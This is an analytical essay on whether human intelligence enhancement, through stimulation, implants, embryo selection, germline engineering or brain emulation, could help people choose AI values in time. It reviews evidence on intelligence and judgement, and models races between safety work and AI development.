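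Evolution gives us a reason to expect little cognitive enhancement from drugs. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, appeals to a principle called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in a well-known story about an intelligence treatment that fails. If evolution could easily have made a change to the brain and did not, the change probably brings no advantage or has some drawback. The principle allows exceptions, because engineers can use materials that evolution never had, such as metal wire. Benson-Tilsen still dismisses cognitive drugs, brain training and ordinary brain–computer interfaces as "weaksauce".

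### Stimulation and implants

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, usually to make the front of the brain more responsive during training. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults trained with real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation improved working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, by 0.19 standard deviations more than sham stimulation (plausible range 0.06 to 0.32).

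The improvement was clear on the tasks people had practised. On other working-memory tasks it was smaller and could have been chance, although the trials could not establish that the two effects differed. Somebody choosing values for an AI would need the benefit to carry over to problems they had not practised, and the evidence for that is weak. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* reports that single sessions of stimulation explained between 2.5 and 4 per cent of the variation in performance and were no better than working-memory training.

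Implants place electrodes inside the brain and have so far been used mainly to restore lost abilities. Neuralink's device has about a thousand electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an implant would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Adding more is difficult because the electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Even a perfect connection would need software whose output helps the brain think, and nobody knows how to write it.

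He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can learn to use each other's signals. Engineers might link distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains, and he thinks this could bring benefits with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. But he is not sure that two linked people would be much better at the philosophical problems that value specification raises.

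### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny association with intelligence. Researchers estimate these associations by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. A polygenic score adds up the associations for the variants that a person or embryo carries. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, so they can choose the one with the highest score without anyone altering its DNA.

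A simple formula gives the expected gain over choosing an embryo at random:

gain ≈ 15 × √(R²/2) × e(n)

The 15 converts the answer into IQ points. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula divides R² by two because only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies between children of the same parents. The other half lies between families, so parents can't select for it among their own embryos. e(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is 0 for one embryo, about 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

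*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) gives a realistic value for R². A score that combined genetic data on intelligence and educational attainment explained 12 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25. The square root of half of 0.12 is about 0.245, and multiplying that by 15 gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos should therefore be about 5.7 points above the average one.

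The same formula gives these expected gains, in IQ points, for better and worse scores:

| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 12% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Two well-known estimates of the gain from embryo selection differ widely because they assume different levels of accuracy in genetic prediction. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred up to about 18.8. They assumed that scientists could read nearly all of the relevant genetic variation, as in the bottom row. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?*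 (2026). Their estimate fits the top row, which roughly matches the accuracy of genetic scores at the time.

Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 3.5 points when the score explains 12 per cent of the variance, and even the largest gain in the table is well short of 30 points. Few couples will have close to a hundred embryos. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many get only two or three viable embryos from an IVF cycle.

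### Why prediction is weaker within a family

The 12 per cent figure is probably too high for choosing among embryos, because the researchers could also use differences between families. A variant may be associated with intelligence because parents who carry it tend to give their children more books, or because it is common in a group that has had better schools. That association helps to predict which of two strangers will do better on a test, but it doesn't help to choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

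Emily Merchant of UC Davis says that the latest polygenic score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. She also cites a 2021 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found no statistically significant difference in expected education between embryos selected for this trait and embryos selected at random from the same parents.

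The geneticist Sasha Gusev makes a similar calculation for IQ in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on his blog The Infinitesimal. He says current polygenic scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance within families and, drawing on a large study of siblings, puts the ceiling for such scores at 14 per cent. In his simulation of 100,000 families, using a score at that ceiling to choose the best of ten embryos added about 6 IQ points. He notes that a person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points on a retest a month later.

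The estimated ceiling may be too low. Short intelligence tests are noisy, which hides part of any genetic effect, so better tests could raise the estimate. Including rare variants that current genetic scores miss might raise it further. But correcting for both would move parents only a row or two down the table, and an average couple would still not produce a genius.

### The companies' claims

Parents can already buy such predictions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight and Nucleus Genomics also predict IQ. One Nucleus client told CBS News that she had spent about $10,000 (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight entered the market with a predictor that it said was worth 6 to 9 extra IQ points, and that it accused Nucleus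 of making misleading predictions.

In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected difference between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have chosen an embryo at random should expect to gain half of that. The company says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With that value, the formula gives an expected gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five, which agrees with the company's own figures. The accuracy of these estimates therefore depends mainly on whether 19 per cent is correct.

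Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry who had taken a verbal and numerical reasoning test, then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on one test. But the adjusted result depends on how unreliable the company assumes the test is, and on how well verbal and numerical questions measure general intelligence.

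A week before the announcement, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest, Freedom Bunker reports. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selecting embryos by a score can raise average intelligence and still often result in choosing the less intelligent embryo. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.45, a score as good as Nucleus claims would identify the more intelligent of two embryos about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

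Independent research published in 2026 has dealt mostly with disease, but some of it applies to intelligence too. *PEStimate*, a model of screening outcomes, shows that earlier work overestimated the benefits by ignoring the chance that the selected embryo never becomes a baby. If each of ten embryos has an even chance of leading to a birth, whatever its score, and the parents try them from the highest score down until one succeeds, the expected IQ gain with a 12 per cent score drops from 5.7 points to about 4.1.

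*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) examined scores for breast cancer. The differences between embryos were usually modest, and the findings did not support using the scores on their own in everyday care. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, concluding that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns that couples who have no fertility problem and choose IVF only for the scores reduce their chances of having a healthy baby, because IVF increases the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy and of premature birth.

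A direct test of the method will take a long time. *Charting the cognitive development of children* found that polygenic scores predicted almost nothing in infancy and became steadily more accurate up to age 25, so testing screened children at nursery school would reveal little about whether the method had worked.

### Engineering a genome

Germline engineering would go further than choosing among existing embryos. Scientists would make an embryo from a cell whose genome contained far more of the favourable variants than any ordinary embryo. Benson-Tilsen calls this "the way that will work".

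He describes several ways to make the cell. Scientists could edit variants in stem cells, or select chromosomes so that the final genome has the best available copies. A third method, iterated meiotic selection, uses meiosis, the process in which the body shuffles DNA to make eggs and sperm. Technicians would induce it in a dish, keep the cells with the highest scores, combine them and repeat. He thinks this could take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000, but scientists would first have to find a way to induce meiosis and get cells that keep growing in culture.

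His estimate of a 50-point gain starts from a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. Such a score has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. If the engineered genome has a score ten standard deviations above average, the child's expected IQ will be one third as far above average, which is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

The problem with families also affects this calculation. If the right figure is the 4.9 per cent that Gusev gives for prediction within families, the correlation is about 0.22 and the same genome adds only 33 points. The calculation also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people continue to add up in a genome unlike any that has existed. They might not, much as adding salt improves a recipe only up to a point. Gene editing faces a further difficulty because a variant in the score may only be near the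 one that affects the brain, in which case editing it would do nothing.

Even a gain of 50 points is much less than Benson-Tilsen wants. He argues that steering the creation of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the time available. He therefore wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above average. A bell curve predicts about one such person in a trillion.

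If cognitive ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 2,300 is already at least 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is around 3.5 million people in a world of eight billion. Raising an average child to that level would be a huge change for the child, but it would not produce a kind of mind that doesn't already exist.

There are several ways to close the gap, all demanding. If the genome were still ten standard deviations above average, the score would have to explain about half of the variance in IQ, instead of the present 12 per cent. With the present score, the genome would have to be about 20 standard deviations above average. Chance would help a little. If engineered children's IQs varied around the expected gain with a standard deviation of 14 points, about one in 20,000 would reach the goal. Starting with exceptionally intelligent parents would improve the odds but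 limit who could take part.

Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is producing the right epigenome, the set of chemical marks that help determine which of a cell's genes are active. A cell with the right DNA cannot yet become a healthy baby, because an embryo also needs the special patterns of marks that eggs and sperm acquire as they form. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish has different patterns, and he says scientists do not fully understand which pattern is needed or how to produce it. Some methods might avoid this problem by taking chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the correct marks.

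Researchers would have to solve these problems through experiments, and his estimates of the rest of the work come from his own calculations and simulations. He says that he made up the numbers in his table comparing the methods. The plan is therefore a research proposal whose largest step is still missing. Even if that step succeeds, a future child cannot consent to the procedure, which is an objection to the ethics of enhancement, not its efficacy.

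### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would not require waiting for anyone to grow up. Scientists would scan a human brain in fine detail, work out how each kind of neuron behaves, and simulate the whole brain. If the simulation thought as the original person did, programmers could run it faster, copy it, and test changes on some copies while leaving others unchanged. The emulated brain could also be larger than one that has to fit inside a skull.

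The scan alone would be a huge task. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also does not show how neurons change over time. Benson-Tilsen says scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron in less than a second but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds. Thinking depends on these slow processes too, because a person working through a difficult problem has to learn and remember along the way.

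Partial success might be more dangerous than failure. A team might fail to copy a particular person but discover how the brain's cortex learns so much from so few examples. AI developers could use that discovery at once, in systems otherwise unlike a human being. The team would then have made advanced AI easier to build without producing the wiser people who were supposed to prepare for it.

A nearly complete brain emulation might also reproduce a person's problem-solving ability without accurately reproducing their motives. The deeper parts of the brain contribute much of a person's motivation, and Benson-Tilsen expects them to need substantially more scientific work than the cortex because their structure is more varied. He considers emulation riskier than the other methods because they start with a normal human brain and modify it.

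### Whether there is time

Drugs and brain stimulation are fast, but their effects are small. The methods that might have large effects on intelligence mostly work on embryos, which take about two decades to become working adults. A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen this year will turn 20 in 2047 and may need several more years of training before she can contribute to research. Germline engineering would take longer because the laboratory work has to come first. If scientists solved the epigenetic problem in ten years, the oldest engineered children would turn 20 in about 2057.

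Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary so widely that enhancing people in time could be either hopeless or quite feasible. In a January 2026 essay, Benson-Tilsen assumes a substantial probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, will arrive within ten years, and a substantial probability that it will not arrive for many decades. If it arrives within ten years, a child born in 2027 would still be at primary school when people had to settle the AI's values, whereas if it takes many decades, she could be in the middle of her career.

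He replies that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AGI helps only if people have some way out of the danger to work towards. The reply has some force, because a plan that works only if AGI arrives late can still be worth starting now, given its long lead time. But the plan's chance of success can't exceed the chance that there is enough time. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AGI is more than 30 years away should give germline engineering at most a one-in-three chance of helping, even if all the biology works.

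The halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want would therefore have to be long. Even children conceived on the day it began would not have grown up after five or ten years, and AI built for biology could not shorten childhood much.

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen estimates that it could add at most two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), and calls even that optimistic. Many of the relevant genes have most of their effect while the brain is developing, and an adult has already passed through the periods when the brain learns most easily. Researchers would also have to get the edits into a large number of brain cells without damaging the DNA. If this worked, an adult who already knew the field could return to work on it, but the method is currently no closer to use than germline engineering.

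## Whether more intelligence brings better judgement or more danger

Even if germline engineering worked and a generation with IQs above 150 grew up in time, choosing an AI's values would require abilities that IQ tests do not measure. One is rationality, which means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence and one's actions to one's goals. Intelligence, in the sense of an ability to solve hard problems, does not guarantee it. Kary Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the method that laboratories use to copy DNA, but he also denied that HIV causes AIDS and took astrology seriously.

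Wisdom is harder to define, but it includes knowing which problems matter, seeing what a plan leaves out, and recognising when to distrust one's own judgement. A surgeon who reads every study correctly and operates brilliantly may still lack it if she never asks whether a dying patient wants another operation. Moral motivation is separate, because a person can see what is right and not care. An intelligent tobacco executive could understand the research on lung cancer and still run a successful campaign to make the public doubt it. He might even be rational by the standard of his own goals.

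In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly enough to include wisdom, philosophical ability and empathy, though not kindness or conscientiousness. On that definition, more intelligence automatically brings better judgement. In practice, though, enhancement would target IQ, and only evidence can show how much those other abilities would improve too.

### Which errors shrink as ability rises

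Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested whether cleverer people are better at seeing their own biases. In their first study, 482 undergraduates read descriptions of well-known errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and rated how prone they and the average student were to each error. The students also reported their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who did better on these measures had slightly larger blind spots.

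West and colleagues found only that clever people are no better at recognising their own biases. Some readers took this to mean that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues themselves say most biases become less common as cognitive ability rises.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) measured reasoning ability with a short test instead of self-reported SAT scores, which are unreliable. In the first of its two experiments, 653 adults rated their own susceptibility to a set of biases at 4.20 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average respondent's at 4.73. This gap is the blind spot. People who reasoned better tended to have slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation.

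The second experiment, with 404 adults, found the same correlation, but this time because more able people rated others as more biased, whereas in the first they had rated themselves as less biased. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question. The instructions say that people in general are biased, which makes it reasonable to rate the average respondent as biased, but they don't imply that the participant is. The blind spot is therefore weak evidence that clever people are overconfident.

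The second experiment also tested whether people committed six of the errors. As ability rose, people's estimates were less affected by irrelevant numbers, and people were less likely to judge a decision by its outcome or to accept a bad argument because its conclusion was believable. The other three errors showed no clear change. They included self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. This is one of the errors that would matter most, because anyone choosing values for a powerful AI would be strongly tempted to confuse what is good with what suits them.

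Myside bias, the habit of producing and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks, matters for the same reason. Stanovich (2013) reviewed research that measured it in many ways and reports that its size has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with greater cognitive ability did so just as much. A higher IQ might therefore help an enhanced person better defend the values she started with.

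Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, went further and argued that skill with numbers can make partisan bias worse. They asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective to anyone who notices only that 223 is the largest number. But about 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, so patients did better without it.

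The researchers showed other participants the same numbers as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime, and varied which conclusion was correct. Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, they were 45 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among people who were worse with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the arithmetic only when their first impression is unwelcome.

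The finding that partisan gaps in accuracy are larger among more numerate people has not replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then tested five political issues with a large representative sample of Americans. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but the gap was no wider among the more numerate. On present evidence, numeracy probably does not make partisan bias worse, but it does not remove it either.

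### People who study ethics for a living

Professional ethicists are a better test than clever undergraduates, because they have spent years on the kind of question that value specification raises. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 573 professors in five American states, who were ethicists, other philosophers or members of other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors, and those differences could have been chance. The researchers also sent the professors e-mails that appeared to come from students, and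 all three groups answered about 60 per cent of them.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there also behaved no better on most questions, although they reported eating less meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran an experiment in which 1,332 students were assigned to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of campus meal purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. Moral reflection can therefore change what people do, at least for a short time and on a single topic.

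The results on conduct matter less than they seem to. An ethicist who condemns eating meat but still eats it may be weak-willed and still correct, and an AI that acted on her judgement would not have her desire to eat meat. Poor conduct would be a serious problem only where the people choosing the values stood to gain from choosing badly.

Unstable judgement is a more direct threat. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles to 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also influenced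 whether philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

All of the philosophers had seen the same cases before they were asked about the principles, so the order of the cases should have made no difference. In a later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order effects did not shrink when they made philosophers pause and consider other ways of describing a case. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue. These philosophers might therefore give different answers about which principle an AI should follow, depending on which example came first. Presenting the cases in several orders and comparing the results could reduce the problem without requiring anyone to be more intelligent.

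### What this shows about people far above the normal range

Almost all of this evidence comes from students, professors and members of the public, and the tests are too short to distinguish a very bright person from an exceptional one. Self-deception might fall sharply above some level of intelligence that nobody in these samples reached, or it might not fall at all.

If wisdom had a correlation of 0.3 with IQ (an invented figure), and the relationship stayed the same at the extremes, people 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, above the average IQ would on average be only one standard deviation above the mean in wisdom. About one person in six is at least that wise, while about one in 2,300 has an IQ that high. Even then, we could not infer from the correlation what would happen if scientists raised IQ deliberately. Intelligence and judgement might be correlated because good schooling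 improves both, for example, in which case a genetic change that raised IQ would not improve judgement.

In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before the age of 13. By their late thirties, about 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with around 2 per cent of Americans. So the benefits of high ability continue above an IQ of 130 or 140. But doctorates, patents and books measure success at recognised tasks, not whether a person chose a good task.

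John von Neumann, whom advocates of enhancement often take as their model, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him asking why people who would bomb the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today. Albert Einstein, facing the same danger, signed a 1955 manifesto urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Both men were among the most intelligent people of their century, yet they disagreed about a catastrophic risk to humanity. Two examples cannot establish a general rule, but they make it hard to believe that extraordinary intelligence alone would lead people to agree on what to do.

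### Dai's objection

Wei Dai supports enhancement combined with a pause in AI development, but he raised a related problem in a 2026 comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Assuming that his own IQ is 145, he estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is. Almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI, and he gives the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Ten years earlier, he says, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it. Now it seems to him that strategic competence, meaning the ability to see what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little about humanity's main weakness and might make things worse by creating more and harder problems.

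The figure of 11 million assumes that test scores worldwide follow a bell curve centred on 100. Another reader pointed out that the figure is too high because the test norms come from rich countries, and Dai reduced it to several million. The correction makes little difference to the argument.

A more important weakness is that intelligence could strongly predict who works on AI risk even if "almost none" of the most intelligent people do. Suppose that 2,000 people work seriously on AI risk and that 500 of them have IQs above 145. If 7.5 million people have IQs that high, one in 15,000 of them works on the problem. The rate for everybody else is about one in 5 million, so the highly intelligent are more than 300 times as likely to work on it. Some of those who don't may have considered the risk and concluded that it is small or that they could not help. Whether that is a failure of judgement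 depends on how large the risk is.

But the same numbers give little support to the case for enhancement. If a programme produced a million more people with IQs above 145 and they behaved like those alive today, only about 67 of them would work on AI risk. Dai once hoped that a significant fraction of philosophers would take up the philosophical problems that bear on AI safety, but he says nearly the opposite has happened.

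Benson-Tilsen's provisional answer is that strategic competence belongs to a class of rare abilities, along with solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people fully, organising large groups and wisdom. Each needs a capable mind combined with high levels of other traits that nobody has identified. Someone who has those traits would still achieve much more with a higher IQ. Someone who lacks them can partly compensate with intelligence, as when a clever person with no natural gift for empathy works hard at imagining how others feel, but a lot of extra intelligence makes up for only a little of what is missing.

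This explains why so few brilliant people are good strategists without implying that intelligence is useless. If one person in 1,000 had the unknown traits, a million enhanced people would include about 1,000 with both those traits and high intelligence. They might be very valuable, but the other 999,000 would also have careers, and some of them would work on AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this, since he concludes that it is worth both learning how to influence the other traits, for example through good parenting, and improving the intellectual culture in which enhanced children would grow up.

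### Two conclusions from the same asymmetry

The safety premise is that enhancing people would reduce the danger on balance. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu gave a reason to doubt this even if intelligent people have no worse motives than others. They argued that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree. Most adults in rich countries could kill several strangers with a car, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Someone who wants to kill a hundred people only needs them to be within reach, but someone who wants to save a hundred has to find that many in danger, know how to rescue them and get there before anyone else does.

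Knowledge increases people's power to do both good and harm, and cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of knowledge. Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. If only 1,000 people know how to make it, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing to use it. If ten million know, at least one of them is almost certainly willing. A general rise in intelligence could move the world from the first case to the second without changing anybody's character, which is why Persson and Savulescu put moral enhancement first.

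Elizabeth Fenton (2010) replied that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of scientific progress, on which moral enhancement itself would depend. Science also supplies defences, such as vaccines against an engineered virus. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very small risk of a catastrophe that ended all worthwhile life deserves special weight, because no later benefit could make up for it. The same reasoning applies to any such catastrophe that cognitive enhancement might prevent, including a small chance that humanity destroys itself by mistake because it lacks scientific ability. The size of the catastrophe therefore cannot settle which policy is safer without estimates of both risks.

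On his blog, tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen accepts that harming is easier than helping, but argues that extra intelligence therefore helps more with good outcomes, since they need more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut into a patient, but healing one requires knowing where to cut and what to do afterwards. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than building a reactor that produces useful power. Likewise, making an AI that causes havoc takes less understanding than making one that benefits people.

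The disagreement depends largely on what people can already do. If they can already cause the harm but don't yet know how to achieve the good, more intelligence adds little danger and much benefit. Nuclear weapons come close to this case, because several governments have them but the world lacks a reliable way to ensure they are never used. If people can do neither, and causing harm takes fewer new ideas, then people whose abilities rise steadily will reach the harmful invention first. AI is closer to this second case if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, nobody has yet built a system that could destroy humanity. His premise that harm is easier then counts against his position, unless people recognise the danger and hold back once they are able to cause it.

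He gives reasons to expect that they would. Smarter developers would more readily work out that a system they were building could kill them, and most leaders of AI research do not want everyone to die. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings against building such a system if they came from large numbers of obviously more capable people. He admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete. For example, a person who understands how viruses spread fears a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible.

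The research on myside bias counts against this, because it found that people of high ability were as one-sided as everyone else in defending what they already thought. So does Dai's observation that brilliant people have mostly ignored the risk. The needle example also concerns a question of fact on which people who know the biology agree, whereas researchers who know a great deal about AI still disagree about how dangerous it is.

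Benson-Tilsen also suggests that enhancement would reduce the demand for advanced AI, because millions of human geniuses could cure diseases and invent the technology people hope AI will provide. This would help only if people wanted AI solely for its results. A company may also want AI because a computer program, unlike an enhanced human, is cheap to copy, needs no salary and doesn't take 20 years to mature.

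### What enhancement would speed up

*HIA and X-risk part 2* contains Benson-Tilsen's own list of ways enhancement might increase the danger. He says he does not actually believe many of them, though some give him pause. Most of the items on the list depend on the idea that extra intelligence speeds up some activities more than others, and that it helps most where difficult ideas are in short supply.

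By that standard, enhancement would most help basic research on how minds and learning work. Basic research on AI is also hard to regulate, because a few people with ordinary computers can do it, whereas inspectors can detect a data centre by its demand for power and chips. Companies that train very large systems depend less on new ideas, but they could recruit many of the enhanced by offering money and status. Children now hear warnings about AI and also see how well AI companies pay. Benson-Tilsen notes that similar warnings have not stopped people from joining those companies so far.

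Safety research may gain less from added talent than AI development does. Someone trying to build a more capable system can run an experiment, see whether it works and combine the result with other people's improvements, so many moderately clever people can contribute. Benson-Tilsen argues that the most important alignment problems appear only in systems that do not exist yet. Much of the progress comes from discovering why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers must understand those failures before they can do anything useful. The work also requires patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas. A few people of extraordinary ability would help both fields, but AI development would also gain from a much larger number of people who are merely bright.

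It is unclear how far this still holds. In Anthropic's August study, AI agents made rapid progress on ten alignment failures using the same cycle of trial and measurement that speeds up AI development. The description best fits problems that have no benchmark, such as choosing values.

Regulation would gain least from greater intelligence, because passing a law on AI involves steps that a few brilliant people can do little to speed up. People have to explain the danger to legislators, negotiate with other countries and wait for the public to consider the issue. If researchers became much faster and legislators did not, researchers might find ways around the rules faster than anyone could write new ones.

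A decision about an AI's values has the same weakness if it needs the public's consent. Suppose such a decision needed ten years of public debate, and enhancement cut the time before a powerful system arrived from 15 years to seven. Enhanced people might offer better arguments, but the public would have three years too few to consider them.

### Open access, secrecy and a small elite

Fairness aside, it is an open question whether enhancement would be safer if many people had it or only a few. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone who wants it will eventually be able to get it, because restricting it would be morally fraught and probably impossible. He argues on his blog that wide access would also be safer, because societies ordinarily depend on a decent majority to restrain a dangerous minority, and the majority can do this more easily if it has the same abilities as the minority.

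That works for dangers such as fraud, which the police can keep under control even if they fail many times. It works much less well when a single failure is irreversible, as in the situation Persson and Savulescu describe. It would also take a long time to begin. If the method works only on embryos, the legislators and inspectors responsible for the first enhanced generation will be older people who were born without it.

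Restricting access to enhancement would allow recipients to be chosen for their character only if the method works on adults. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want people who are visibly altruistic before they are enhanced. The methods with the largest potential effect start with an embryo, whose character nobody can examine. A programme could choose the parents, whose example would have some influence, but it could not ensure that the child would grow up to share their aims.

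A small group of enhanced people might also become so close that they make the same mistakes at the same time and are less likely to correct one another. Outsiders might trust them too much, and they might trust themselves too much after getting used to being cleverer than everyone around them. Companies could recruit them together. In the worst case, they might persuade everyone else to let them build an advanced AI before it was safe. Such a group would be especially dangerous if it were choosing an AI's values, because no one in it would object to an error they all shared.

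Secrecy adds another danger, because if one government did not share its enhancement programme, others might fear falling permanently behind and speed up their work on AI to compensate. An AI company might do the same if it expected enhanced people to replace it or shut it down. Such a race could start many years before the first enhanced child was old enough to help, so a secret programme could increase the danger even if it failed.

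The first people to use the technology may be unusual too. Parents who ignored a taboo on enhancement might also be overconfident or inclined to ignore rules in general, and might pass those attitudes on to their children. A government that allowed enhancement against international pressure might also resist international limits on AI. These risks would be smaller if enhancement became legal and socially accepted before many people used it.

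### A race in invented numbers

Even if enhancement sped up safety work and AI development equally, it might not help. Suppose safety work needs 40 more years at its present pace and developers will have a dangerous AI in 30. If enhancement doubled the speed of both from today, safety work would take 20 years and the dangerous AI 15. The dangerous AI would still come first, and 15 years earlier than it would have without enhancement.

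For safety work to finish first, enhancement must speed it up by more than 40/30, or 4/3, as much as it speeds up AI development. If development doubled in speed, for example, safety work would have to become more than 2.67 times as fast. The requirement becomes stricter the later enhancement arrives. After 20 years at the present pace, safety work would need 20 more years and the dangerous AI only ten, so safety work would have to speed up more than twice as much. In general, if enhancement arrives in year *t*, the ratio of the two increases must be greater than:

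(40 − *t*) ÷ (30 − *t*)

| Enhancement arrives in year | Safety work left (years) | AI development left (years) | Safety must speed up more than this many times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 29 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Methods that work on embryos take about two decades to benefit anyone, so only the rows from year 20 onwards apply to them. If AI development makes better use of talent than safety work does, a claim on Benson-Tilsen's list, the ratio would be less than one and enhancement would make the outcome worse in every row.

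A pause in AI development changes the calculation because only safety work continues. Suppose enhancement arrives in year 20 and doubles the speed of both. Safety work then needs ten more years and AI development five, so safety work would finish first if development paused for more than five years. Without enhancement, the pause would have to last more than ten years. Enhancement that gave safety work no advantage in an open race would therefore still halve the pause required.

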